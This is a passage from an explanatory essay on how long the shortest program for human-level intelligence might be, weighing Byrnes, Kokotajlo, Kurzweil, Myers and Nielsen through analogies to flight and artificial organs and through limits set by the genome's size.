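*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, February 2026) attributes much of the algorithmic progress in language models to the Transformer, the network design they have used since about 2018. Byrnes estimates that all later improvements to the core learning algorithm have together made training perhaps ten times more efficient.

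He checks this against GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. A recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, which is about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better training data for 8, adjustments to the particular hardware for 2.5, and a better learning algorithm for 5:

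6 × 8 × 2.5 × 5 = 600.

The factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he is not remotely an expert on this. He takes the history as modest support for the idea that researchers get close to the best version of a method quite quickly. If a learner needed thousands of separate tricks, the learning algorithm's share would probably be much larger and keep growing.

AI systems produced original mathematics in 2026, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a comment on his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes still maintained that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever", but said he was stating this opinion without defending it.

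He explained that mathematicians built an enormous structure of concepts over the centuries, each resting on earlier ones. A language model absorbs that structure by imitating human text, and further training adjusts it a little. Mathematicians who read the new result could fit it into concepts they already had, whereas a teenager who wants to understand the most advanced number theory needs years of study. The difference in scale is real, but the standard it sets is what whole communities achieved over generations, which no individual human would meet.

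### One innovation or twenty

The genome limits the total size of the brain's design, but it has room for twenty separate innovations as easily as for one. Suppose that human intelligence depends on twenty, and that each takes a thousand lines of code. Together they come to

20 × 1,000 × 40 × 8 = 6.4 million bits,

about a twentieth of Nielsen's 125 million. The cortex alone, with its half-dozen layers of different cells and connections, could easily contain several.

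The larger number is more likely because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, evolution has no foresight. It would have had great difficulty finding an algorithm that did nothing until all its parts were in place, unless the algorithm was simple enough to find almost in one step. So the brain's method probably consists of many improvements, each of which made some ancestor a little cleverer.

One of these improvements may still have brought most of the benefit. Parts that began as optional can also become indispensable. A stone arch rests on a wooden frame while masons build it, but once they take the frame away, removing a stone would make the arch collapse. Similarly, someone who copied a modern brain piece by piece might get nothing useful until the last piece was in, even though every ancestral brain worked.

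Byrnes accepts that the brain has several essential parts, but he says AI researchers already know about many of them, such as learning from reward, and that the cortex is the piece they lack. He expects an incomplete version to do nothing that language models can't already do, so the work will be nearly finished by the time anyone is impressed. *Foom & Doom 1* adds that if developers do get stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the brain's little tricks once they understood the broad outline. That might help them complete the program quickly, but a program that needs many little tricks is still longer than its core.

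Byrnes and his critics mostly argue about how suddenly powerful AI might arrive, which depends heavily on whether it requires one innovation or twenty. The number of innovations matters much less to the length of the program, since even twenty thousand lines is very short for something that can learn any human trade.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes thinks a simple principle could exist without anyone having found it yet, despite the money to be made from it. He concedes that very profitable inventions rarely turn up long after they first became possible, but some do, and one of his examples is wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the study of cause and effect, where researchers were confused for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

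Another of Byrnes's examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carried a million-dollar prize. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had proved it because it was hard, and that its eventual proof need not be intricate. He pointed out that many proofs look elegant in hindsight although they took a lot of work to find.

Byrnes thinks that the new kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar range in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) with a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law, by which a wait that has already lasted t years will probably last about t more. In a common version of the rule, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

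x / (t + x),

which is one half when x = t and one quarter when x = t/3. The Transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and about five. The calculation uses nothing but dates, and it assumes that there is another such idea to find.

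Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a simple principle would lead to sudden progress. In a comment on Byrnes's 2025 essay, he pointed out that language models also have a fairly simple core, and that much of how they work would fit in a thirty-page guide, but that getting them this far took many years of research. Alexander's list of the landmark discoveries behind them is short: neural networks, networks with several layers, deep learning, the Transformer, training on human feedback, and letting a model reason at length before it answers.

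This gives some support to the view that a few simple ideas can achieve a lot. It is a problem for Byrnes's view, because the method he says lacks the core seems at least as simple as the core is supposed to be. Greenblatt finds the brain much more complex than a language model. If Byrnes and Greenblatt are both right, the shortest program that can do everything a person can do may be longer than the recipe for today's AI.

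### How short is simple?

None of these writers claims that the algorithm would fit on a page. Cannell thinks that the simplest possible universal learner is probably quite simple, but that practical ones are "too complex to reduce to a few lines of math". He expects most of the genome's complexity to go into the machinery for learning and reward. Greenblatt's thirty pages would come to roughly 90 kilobytes, although a guide for experts can omit much that a program must include. Nielsen expects more than a thousand lines, or 40 kilobytes, and looks for the principles of human thought within about 16 megabytes.

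Byrnes doesn't say how long the core is. His only limit is that the brain's whole algorithm must fit in the genome, which holds 750 megabytes at two bits for each of its 3 billion letters. The 200-megabyte program imagined earlier for Minsky's theory would also fit.

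## The view that the brain's complexity is little evidence either way

Minsky took the brain's many different regions as a sign that intelligence needs a great deal of machinery. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that such facts are almost no evidence, because evolution would have produced an intricate brain whether or not a simple design could do the same work. He was answering people who thought the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) must be far off.

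He considers a world in which a fairly simple neural network would be enough, as long as it was ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. He thinks human brains in that world would look exactly as they do in ours, and he gives five reasons.

Evolved things are generally hard to understand, even when a simple design could do the same job. Before the Wright brothers flew, people who saw buzzards soar without flapping supposed that the birds drew some lifting essence out of the air. Hardly anyone realised that the air itself rises and sinks. The theory of flapping flight is still incomplete, but people have been building planes without it for more than a century.

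Brain tissue is also a burden on the body. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a brain ten times larger would need about twice as much energy as the whole body now uses. It would also be heavy to carry and too large for a mother to give birth to. Natural selection therefore favours any module, instinct or trick that produces the same abilities with less tissue, and each of these makes the design longer to describe.

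Experience is scarce too. An animal with a childhood ten times longer has far more chances to be eaten before it breeds. An antelope that had to learn about lions by trial and error would usually be killed on its first attempt, so it does better if some of its behaviour is innate.

Kokotajlo's fourth reason is that small optimisations are easy for evolution to add. Natural selection acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, whereas a human engineer has to think of each improvement and then keep track of it.

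A brain with no instincts might be extremely capable and still leave no descendants, since it would have no particular interest in food, sex or its own children. Kokotajlo suggests that most of the brain's complexity may direct its owner towards reproduction without adding to its abilities.

This last suggestion is the most speculative. A program that matches human abilities doesn't need to want children, so it could leave out some of the machinery for motivation, but probably not all of it. Babies pay special attention to faces and voices, which surely helps them learn to talk, and a learner with no preferences about what to attend to might learn very little. Some of what looks like motivation may therefore be part of the learning algorithm.

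The reasons about tissue and experience are stronger, but they describe a trade-off. Evolution favors complex designs that need fewer neurons and a shorter childhood. A programmer can use a simpler design with more size and training only if these can replace the complex design's tricks. Kokotajlo assumes that they can, in order to work out what brains would then look like. His five reasons don't prove this assumption and aren't meant to.

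### How far a complex brain should move the odds

The argument is easier to assess as a calculation. Let S be the hypothesis that some simple design is enough for human abilities, C the hypothesis that only a complex one is, and E the observation that the human brain is complex. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

P(C | E) / P(S | E) = [P(C) / P(S)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | S)].

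The left side is the odds on C after looking at the brain. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation favours C.

If only a complex design works, a working brain is almost certain to be complex, so let P(E | C) be 99%. The other probability is in dispute. The table starts from even odds and shows how the result changes with that probability. The percentages are invented for illustration.

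| Chance that evolution makes a complex brain although a simple one would do | Likelihood ratio | Probability that only a complex design works |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 50% | 1.98 | 66% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 91% |

Kokotajlo's five reasons all support a figure near the top of the first column. If he is right, someone who is undecided about whether an intelligent algorithm must be complex should remain undecided after learning how complex the brain is.

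The bottom row applies to somebody who believes that evolution usually finds the simplest workable design. For that person, the brain's intricacy is strong evidence that simple designs fail. Cannell's claim that short designs are exponentially easier to find lends support to this belief, which is awkward for him because he wants to conclude that the learner is simple. But evolution builds designs up piece by piece, and nothing in that process favours simplifying them afterwards.

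A long list of the brain's complexities is not much stronger evidence than a short one, because the items on it aren't independent. If they were, twenty observations, each with a ratio of 1.04, would together raise the probability of C from 50% to about 70%. But the same history of piecemeal evolution would account for all of them, so somebody who already expects evolved organs to be intricate learns very little from the twentieth example. A narrower discovery could be much stronger evidence. For instance, if neuroscientists found one short rule that governed learning in the whole cortex, that would be far easier to explain on S than on C.

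### Engines and the first flight

Kokotajlo supports his claim about what evolution would do by comparing brains with birds. He invents an optimist of the late 1800s who says that people will fly within a few years of building engines as powerful for their weight as bird muscle. A sceptic replies that nobody understands how birds soar or how they steer without crashing, and that no machine can grow new feathers. Their modern counterparts argue about neural networks. The optimist thinks that size and training time are what matter, and expects human-level AI within a few years of the first brain-sized network trained for the equivalent of a human lifetime.

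Before he had any data, Kokotajlo had a hunch that the optimist about flight was right. Halfway through a first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, mostly from before 1910. On the resulting graph, engines improve over time, and the first flight comes at about the point where they catch up with birds.

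He explains that the data are rough. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of an entire locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The figure for birds comes from a single species, though Kokotajlo thinks doubling or halving it would barely change how the graph looks.

Other sources allow a check. According to *1903 Engine*, a history of the Wrights' motor, the engine produced 12 horsepower and weighed 180 pounds. The brothers had calculated that they needed at least 8 horsepower from no more than 200 pounds. For muscle, *Birds repurpose the role of drag and lift* measured small parrots called parrotlets on short flights between perches. *Adaptations for extremely high muscular power output* reports the highest power for its weight yet measured in any muscle over a full contraction cycle, from a quail taking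 off to escape. In the same units, the engine and the muscles compare as follows.

| Source of power | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Minimum the Wrights thought they needed | 66 |
| The Wrights' engine | 110 |
| Parrotlet flight muscle, averaged over a wingbeat | 211 |
| Quail flight muscle in an escape take-off | about 400 |
| Samuel Langley's engine, 1903 | about 700 |

"Parity" is a loose description, because the Wrights flew with about half the parrotlet's power per kilogram and about a quarter of the quail's.

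The last row is stronger evidence that power wasn't all that mattered. Langley was the head of the Smithsonian Institution, and his assistant Charles Manly developed a 120-pound engine that produced 52 horsepower. According to Google Arts & Culture, no engine in the world had a better ratio of power to weight until 1906. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* reports that on October 7, 1903, Langley's plane went straight from its launching track into the Potomac. On December 8 its wings snapped and it fell in again, nearly drowning Manly. Nine days later the Wrights flew with an engine that had less than a sixth of the power per pound. Langley had enlarged a small model that flew well without allowing for the much greater drag on the full-sized machine, whereas the Wrights had spent years flying full-sized gliders.

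Kokotajlo can accommodate this. He claims that more power makes a working design easier to find, not that it makes a bad design work. He says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times stronger. In his view, the first people to fly succeeded because of their insight, but the decade in which it happened depended on the engines available. Langley's failure fits that account, since he and the Wrights were ready to try very different designs within the same few months. It also shows how valuable the right knowledge was, since the Wrights succeeded with a far weaker engine.

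Energy efficiency supports him better. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with ten machines by how far they carry each kilogram per unit of energy. The wandering albatross did about fifty times better than the Wright Flyer. The Flyer could still fly, though an albatross that inefficient would starve. A Boeing 747 is still almost four times worse than the albatross, but the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft that AI Impacts added in 2022, is about fifty times better. AI Impacts considers this weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, because the sample is small and none of the entries was built purely for efficiency.

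The 747 has about six million parts, roughly half of them fasteners. Engineers who want to carry hundreds of people cheaply and safely also end up with complicated machines, as one would expect from Kokotajlo's reasons. The first plane was simple because it only had to get off the ground. Zador has remarked that planes still can't dive into the sea and catch a fish, as some birds can.

Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight real but weak evidence, mainly because it is one case. He would like a survey of attempts to build things that have an obvious biological counterpart, to see whether flight was typical. Flight may have been unusually easy, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved powered flight separately, whereas human-level intelligence has appeared only once.

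### Kidneys, hearts and livers

Artificial organs provide some of the missing cases. They are also direct evidence about the disputed number in the likelihood calculation, because people have since learned whether something simpler than what evolution built would work.

A human kidney contains about a million filtering units, each with its own blood supply and a long tube that reabsorbs what the body needs. A dialysis machine runs blood along one side of a thin membrane and a salt solution along the other, and waste passes through the membrane into the solution. The principle is simple, and it keeps many people alive. The American Nephrology Nurses Association puts the number of people on dialysis in the United States at 551,000.

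But the dialysis machine's simple design replaces only the kidney's most urgent function. Healthy kidneys also make a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, and they convert vitamin D into its active form. The machine does neither, so many patients need drugs as well. The nurses' association reports that half of those who have haemodialysis at a clinic die within five years. Some of these deaths have other causes, since many of the patients are old or have other serious illnesses.

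The heart is a better example for Kokotajlo. Texas Heart Institute's *BiVACOR® Total Artificial Heart* describes a titanium pump with a single moving part, a spinning rotor that magnets hold in place without touching it. The pump replaces both ventricles, the chambers that push blood to the lungs and around the body, and it looks nothing like a heart. Surgeons first implanted one in July 2024. Scientific American reported that five American men lived on an early version in hospital for up to a month, and all five later went home with donor hearts. An Australian patient received an improved version that November. Monash University's *Australia's first durable total artificial heart implant announced as a success* reports that he was the first person to leave hospital with the device. He lived on it for over three months before his transplant.

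Older artificial hearts have many parts and often break down, so engineers are making progress by simplifying them, though slowly. Surgeons have worked on total artificial hearts for more than six decades, as Bagley (2026) recounts in *With "Real Momentum," Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter*, and the devices still serve mainly to keep people alive until a donor heart arrives. Fernandez (2026), in *First UCSF Health Patient to Move from Total Artificial Heart to Transplant*, describes a 37-year-old who spent several months on one while waiting for a transplant. The remaining problems of blood clots, infection, power supply and wear are serious, but they don't make the pump's design long to write down.

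Nobody has built a lasting replacement for the liver. Some machines can remove poisons from the blood for a few days while a patient recovers or waits for a transplant. But the liver also makes the proteins that let blood clot, produces bile, stores and releases sugar, and breaks down drugs and ammonia, among hundreds of other chemical functions. Some experimental devices pass the patient's blood over living liver cells, so they still depend on cells that evolution produced.

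The difference is in how much detail it takes to describe what each organ does. A heart has to pump about five litres of blood a minute at a certain pressure, and more during exercise, which one physical process can do. A liver has to carry out a long list of reactions, most of which need a different enzyme. Any mechanism that does all of them has to contain that detail in some form, however well it is designed.

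Minsky thought that intelligence, like the liver's work, consisted of many different processes, though he didn't make the comparison himself. People can certainly do many different things. But people, unlike livers, can learn new abilities by watching one another, so a long list of abilities needn't require a long learning algorithm. Evolution built the heart, the liver and the brain in intricate detail, yet a rotor can pump blood in place of the heart. The brain's intricacy therefore doesn't show whether it is more like the heart or the liver.

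### Data efficiency as a test case

Kokotajlo objects to a particular pattern of argument, though he allows that facts about the brain can count as evidence. In this pattern, somebody names a property X that seems important to how the brain works, adds that nobody knows how to give it to an AI and that evolution took ages to produce it, and concludes that transformative AI is not near. Kokotajlo's objection is that there would be plenty of such properties even if transformative AI were about to arrive. The argument also has to show that X is probably necessary for transformative AI, and that people won't work out how to achieve it soon after they have large enough networks and long enough training. If the question is instead the length of the shortest program, the second condition becomes that X takes a lot of bits to specify, regardless of when somebody discovers it.

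His example of X is data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from a little experience. With help from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he sketches the best argument he can that transformative AI needs data efficiency and won't have it for decades. There is plenty of data for call-centre work or driving lorries, but a transformative AI would have to do things like run companies, lead armies and design new chips. If it learned such a job much more slowly than a person, the world would have changed by the time it was competent, or it would have made very damaging mistakes while learning. The argument for the delay is that researchers have already tried for decades to achieve data efficiency, and that larger networks need less data but still far too much.

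Kokotajlo thinks this is a good argument but wasn't persuaded by it. He had made up the supporting claims because they sounded plausible, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as well that a flying machine needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that learning to control one in the air would take many decades. Flying machines turned out not to need that much efficiency, and people learned to control them sooner than that.

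Researchers had not closed the gap by early 2026. That January, investors put $180 million into a two-month-old laboratory with eleven staff, founded to train models on far less data, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). The laboratory's pitch, reproduced in startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, is that people see at most a few billion tokens of text by adulthood (a token is a word or part of one). Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion in 2024, thousands of times more. *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, by Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, calls this gap the problem likely to define the next wave of AI. Sequoia's enthusiasm is weak evidence because it has a stake in the laboratory, but few investors would pay that much to solve a problem that somebody had already solved.

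The comparison makes people look slightly more efficient with data than they are, because it leaves out everything they see, hear and touch. Machines have done much better in narrower settings. Within a year of Kokotajlo's essay, EfficientZero matched or beat human testers on at least half of 26 Atari video games after two hours of play on each. A trained language model can also often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so it needs most of its data for the original training.

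Some tasks require more data efficiency than others. Language models produced original mathematics in 2026 although they had trained on far more text than any mathematician could read, so some demanding work doesn't require data efficiency. Running a new kind of company might require it, since nobody has a million examples to learn from. The definition of intelligence used here includes learning an unfamiliar trade, which requires a program to learn quickly, either in training or afterwards.

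Even if X is necessary, it may not take many bits to specify. Aidan Smith, one of the laboratory's founders, suspects that models which learn from less data may have to be larger, and cites the brain as a precedent. A larger model takes more computation to run, but the program that creates it is hardly any longer. Specifying a network with ten trillion adjustable connections takes only one more digit than specifying one with a trillion. If Smith is wrong, and learning from less data instead depends on thousands of separate innate assumptions about the world, the program would have to include them all.

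### Whether costly tissue must earn its keep

A natural objection to Kokotajlo's whole view is that the brain's complexity must be useful, because evolution would have removed any that wasn't. The brain is only about 2% of the body's weight but uses a disproportionate share of its energy. If a simpler brain would have worked just as well, animals that had one could have used the energy saved to have more offspring.

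The objection confuses the energy a brain uses with the length of its description. Energy use depends on how many cells the brain has and how active they are, and hardly at all on how many bits it takes to describe them. Two brains with the same number of equally active neurons need the same amount of food, even if a short rule wired one of them and a long list of special cases wired the other. Selection for lower energy use removes tissue, and it will make the design longer if a specialised circuit saves a few million neurons. The brain's high energy use is good evidence that our ancestors got something valuable from a lot of computation. An intelligent program may therefore need a lot of computation too, but it could still be short.

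Selection also can't remove every slightly wasteful feature. In a breeding population of N individuals, whether a mutation spreads or disappears depends mostly on chance if its disadvantage is well below 1/(2N). Geneticists often use a long-run N of about 10,000 for human ancestors, which puts the threshold at 1 in 20,000. Selection would therefore have almost no effect on a needless complication that led its carriers to have one fewer child in every 100,000.

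Moreover, a part can become indispensable without ever having improved anything. Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution, a term Arlin Stoltzfus introduced in 1999. Suppose protein A does a job alone, and protein B happens to stick to it without helping or harming. Later a mutation damages A. A would now fail on its own, but B holds it in shape, so the animal is no worse off and the mutation can spread. From then on the animal needs both proteins to do what A used to do alone. The change could reverse, but only if another mutation repaired A before B disappeared. There are usually many more ways to damage a protein than to repair it, so such dependencies accumulate over millions of years.

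Joseph Thornton's laboratory found a similar case in yeast in 2012. Cells make some of their compartments acidic with a molecular pump that contains a ring of proteins. Animals build this ring from two kinds of protein and fungi from three, because a gene was duplicated in an ancestor of the fungi. Thornton's group reconstructed the single ancestral protein and put it into yeast that lacked both of its descendants, and the pump worked. Modern yeast needs both descendants because each has lost the ability to fit into some of the ring positions that the ancestor could fill.

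Nobody has measured how much of the brain's complexity arose in this way. But the possibility that some of it did affects how to interpret experiments in which damage to one part of a brain destroys an ability. Deleting either of the two yeast genes stops the pump, and a biologist who knew only that might reasonably conclude that such a pump needs three kinds of protein.

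## How much of the brain's design fits in the genome

Parents pass on what evolution has built into the human brain almost entirely through DNA. The size of the genome therefore limits how much innate design the brain can have, however intricate it looks when fully developed.

DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each letter carries at most two bits, and the 3 billion letters of the human genome hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People inherit two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the second adds only about 5 megabytes, enough to list its differences from the first, because any two human genomes match at about 99.9% of their letters.

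Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome with a list of every connection in the brain. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the list comes to

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 620,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador rounds this up to at least six orders of magnitude.)

The genome of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to list which of the worm's neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with a row and a column for each neuron, and a one or a zero in each cell to show whether the two connect, has 302² = 91,204 entries. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters, or 200 million bits, so it could hold this table two thousand times over. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. The human genome is only about thirty times longer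 than the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm.

So the human genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of the wires. Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, though a brain wired that way couldn't do much. A more useful kind of rule relies on molecules on the surface of each cell, which growing nerve fibres use to find their destinations. If each kind of molecule is either present or absent, 34 kinds are enough to give each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons a unique label.

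### Kurzweil's smaller figure

Kurzweil, who cited the size of the genome in his argument against Allen, thinks that the brain's design takes up much less than 750 megabytes. He says that lossless compression reduces the genome from about 800 million bytes to 50 million. He assigns half of that to the brain, or 25 million bytes, which he equates to a million lines of code. In an earlier Edge essay, *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that the whole genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information.

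Lossless compression can't shrink the genome to anywhere near Kurzweil's 50 megabytes. The best programs for compressing DNA need roughly 1.6 bits per letter, which leaves about 600 megabytes. Kurzweil pointed out that one sequence, Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times, but the copies have mutated separately for millions of years, and a lossless file has to record every difference between them. To reach 50 megabytes, he has to discard letters, which requires knowing which ones matter.

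Geneticists can estimate how much of the genome matters from the effects of mutations. If a letter can change without harm, it probably doesn't specify anything important. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* estimates that mutations are harmful at 9.0 to 9.2% of the letters in noncoding DNA, the roughly 98% of the genome that doesn't encode proteins. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* draws on a comparison of 240 mammals showing that natural selection has acted against changes in about 13% of the human genome, and strongly in 3.5%.

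| Share of the genome that matters | Size at two bits per letter |
|---|---|
| All of it | 750 megabytes |
| 13% | 98 megabytes |
| 9% | 68 megabytes |
| 3.5% | 25 megabytes |

Kurzweil's 50 megabytes is thus a reasonable guess, although his method doesn't lead to it. The smaller figures could be too low, because two stretches of DNA that back each other up may both look dispensable. They could also be too high, because many of these letters help build livers and bones. Only the 750 megabytes is a firm limit on what the DNA itself can hold.

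### Myers's objection

In August 2010 the biologist PZ Myers rejected the whole approach in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He thinks the genome is data and the program is development itself, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, using molecular tools the genome supplies. Anyone who wanted to derive a brain from the sequence would have to simulate that whole process.

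One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein with 184 amino acids that helps to control how cells multiply. It activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, which biologists had to discover by experiment because they couldn't work it out from the sequence. Myers complains that Kurzweil would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes. Myers seems to have counted a byte for each amino acid and then divided by sixteen, Kurzweil's compression ratio for the whole genome. A chain of 184 units, each of one of twenty kinds, takes about 100 bytes, which is still very little for a molecule with such complicated effects.

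But a program doesn't have to list those effects if it can calculate them. The laws of chemistry that govern RHEB also govern every other protein, so a simulation only has to include them once. Myers noted in 2010 that nobody could yet calculate a protein's folded shape from its sequence. Ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicted the shapes of most proteins in a standard test. Working out everything a protein does is much harder, and Myers was right to predict that nobody would manage it by 2020. The difficulty of calculating the genome's effects is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates, but it doesn't change the genome's length.

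Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from its genome, and had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would require trillions of lines of code. Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't limit the complexity of the software people run on it, and that writing a perfect emulator of the chip doesn't also produce the game *Halo: Reach*. If a process starts from a small seed and later steps keep adding information, the size of the seed can't limit the complexity of the result.

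This is correct for an adult brain, which contains a great deal of learned information, such as French vocabulary, that isn't in the genome. But someone has to install *Halo* on a processor, whereas a child in Paris learns French without anyone programming it in. Whatever enables the child to do that must be in the brain before the learning starts, and the genome might limit the length of this learning algorithm.

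Myers's argument could still apply to the learner if development added a lot of design before learning began. Interactions between cells can't do this on their own, however many there are. A comment under *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One such machine has five internal states and can be fully described in about 50 bits. It runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and leaves 4,098 ones on the tape with zeros among them. Everything it writes follows from those 50 bits. Likewise, development can only add information that comes from outside the genome.

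### What comes from outside the genome

There are only a few places it could come from. If K(newborn) is the length of the shortest program that produces a particular newborn's brain, then

K(newborn) ≤ G + P + E + W + R,

where G is the genome, P the rules of physics and chemistry, E the state of the egg cell, W the signals that arrive from the womb, and R a record of all the chance events along the way.

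The length of a description depends on the machine that reads it, which here is the rules P. If an engineer built a computer that stored a complete human brain and printed it out whenever someone typed a 1, the description of a brain on that computer would be one bit long. If cells worked this way, we could learn nothing about the complexity of the brain's design from the size of the genome. But much the same cellular machinery reads the genomes of yeast, oak trees and worms, so it can't contain much that is specific to human brains. The table that matches DNA's 64 three-letter words to twenty amino acids and a stop signal takes only 64 × log₂ 21 ≈ 281 bits. The genome also encodes the molecules that do the reading.

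An egg also contains thousands of kinds of molecules, in particular amounts and places. A generous allowance might be 10 bits to record the amount of each of 20,000 kinds in each of 1,000 regions of the egg, which comes to 25 megabytes. Chemical marks on the DNA, which affect which genes are active, might add 3.5 megabytes, at one bit for each of about 28 million sites. Recording the exact position of every molecule would take far more space, but the molecules never stop moving, and eggs with different arrangements of them grow into equally normal babies.

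Cloning also suggests that the egg adds little information. Dolly the sheep grew from the nucleus of a Finn Dorset cell placed in a Scottish Blackface egg, and she was a Finn Dorset. The egg may have supplied information that all sheep share, but nobody has found a store of heritable information in eggs nearly as large as the DNA. With the allowances above, the limit rises from 750 megabytes to about 780, plus whatever it takes to simulate the chemistry.

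The brain's dependence on its environment is harder to account for. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, a post on Skepticblog, mostly sides with Myers, arguing that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs light to develop properly, depth perception needs input from both eyes, and the language areas need to hear language. So the genome doesn't specify a finished brain that only has to learn facts. But light and speech are forms of experience that engineers could also give a machine.

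*Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* argues that evolution can use the environment as a programmer uses a "standard library" of routines that somebody else has written. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, every child will learn the concept of a bear, even though the genome contains no description of one. The genome might also contain an instruction to copy a learned circuit from one brain region to another, which would be far shorter than a description of the circuit.

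This makes it easier to see how a short genome could lead to such detailed results. It also means that a program no longer than the genome might be enough only for a machine that has a body, parents and a childhood, or good substitutes for them. Otherwise the program might need to be longer to make up for what the machine missed.

### Chance is not design

Myers also argued that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is as unique as a snowflake, and that these differences matter although the genome doesn't specify them. Recording such differences can take a lot of space. Suppose each neuron in the cortex connects to 100 of its nearest 1,000 neighbours at random. Recording which neighbours one neuron connects to takes about 464 bits. For 16 billion neurons, that is about 930 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the genome.

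Random details of the brain are not part of its design if different ones would have worked just as well. Identical twins start with nearly the same genome and end up with different fine wiring, yet both learn to talk. Neurons may well have to differ from one another for the brain to work, as Myers says, but a program can make them differ with a random-number generator a few lines long. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a compression method that stores a range of likely values for each connection and then draws one at random. In an earlier essay for Edge, Kurzweil similarly described the genome as specifying processes that start from randomness and then organise themselves.

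Myers is right that the genome isn't a blueprint in which each gene corresponds to a piece of the brain. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, suggest that it is a generative model. They compare it to a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data such as a photograph into a few numbers and then builds a photograph from them. In this comparison, evolution compresses information into the genome, and development uses it to build the organism. This would explain why most traits depend on many genes. But a generative model also has a length, so the genome can still limit the amount of innate design even if it works this way.

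### The difference between humans and chimpanzees

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen guesses that the difference between human and chimpanzee brains takes 125 million bits, or 16 megabytes, to describe. The two genomes differ at roughly 125 million letters, or 250 million bits at two bits each, and Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of those bits concern the brain. The result is equivalent to about 25 million words of English, or thirty King James Bibles.

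Nielsen's count dates from a time when geneticists couldn't read the most repetitive parts of ape genomes. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) published nearly complete sequences for six species. They found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome fails to line up one-to-one with the genome it is compared with. For humans and chimpanzees, Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* gives a total difference of about 15%, or 450 million letters. With Nielsen's other assumptions unchanged, the difference between the brains rises to 450 million bits, or 56 megabytes.

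This larger number is a poor measure of design. According to Yoo and colleagues, some of the gaps appear only because repetitive DNA is hard to align. Live Science reports that chimpanzees differ from one another by up to 9% on the same measure, yet they all have the same kind of mind.

Nielsen's method also overcounts the information in duplicated DNA. If a stretch of 100,000 letters occurs once in chimpanzees and twice in humans, the method counts 200,000 bits, but an instruction to copy the stretch needs only its starting point, length and destination, which take about 80 bits. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi and Khajehabdollahi, 2026) points out that evolution often copies a working part and then finds a new use for the copy. Several human-only genes that biologists connect with the evolution of the frontal cortex arose from duplications. So a change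 that matters a great deal to the brain may take very few bits to describe.

Counting only single-letter changes gives a lower estimate. Where the two genomes line up, about one letter in a hundred differs, or some 30 million in total. Listing each one's position and new letter takes about 36 megabytes. If a tenth of them are at places that matter, the list shrinks to 3.6 megabytes, and it is probably shorter still because selection removes many changes at such places.

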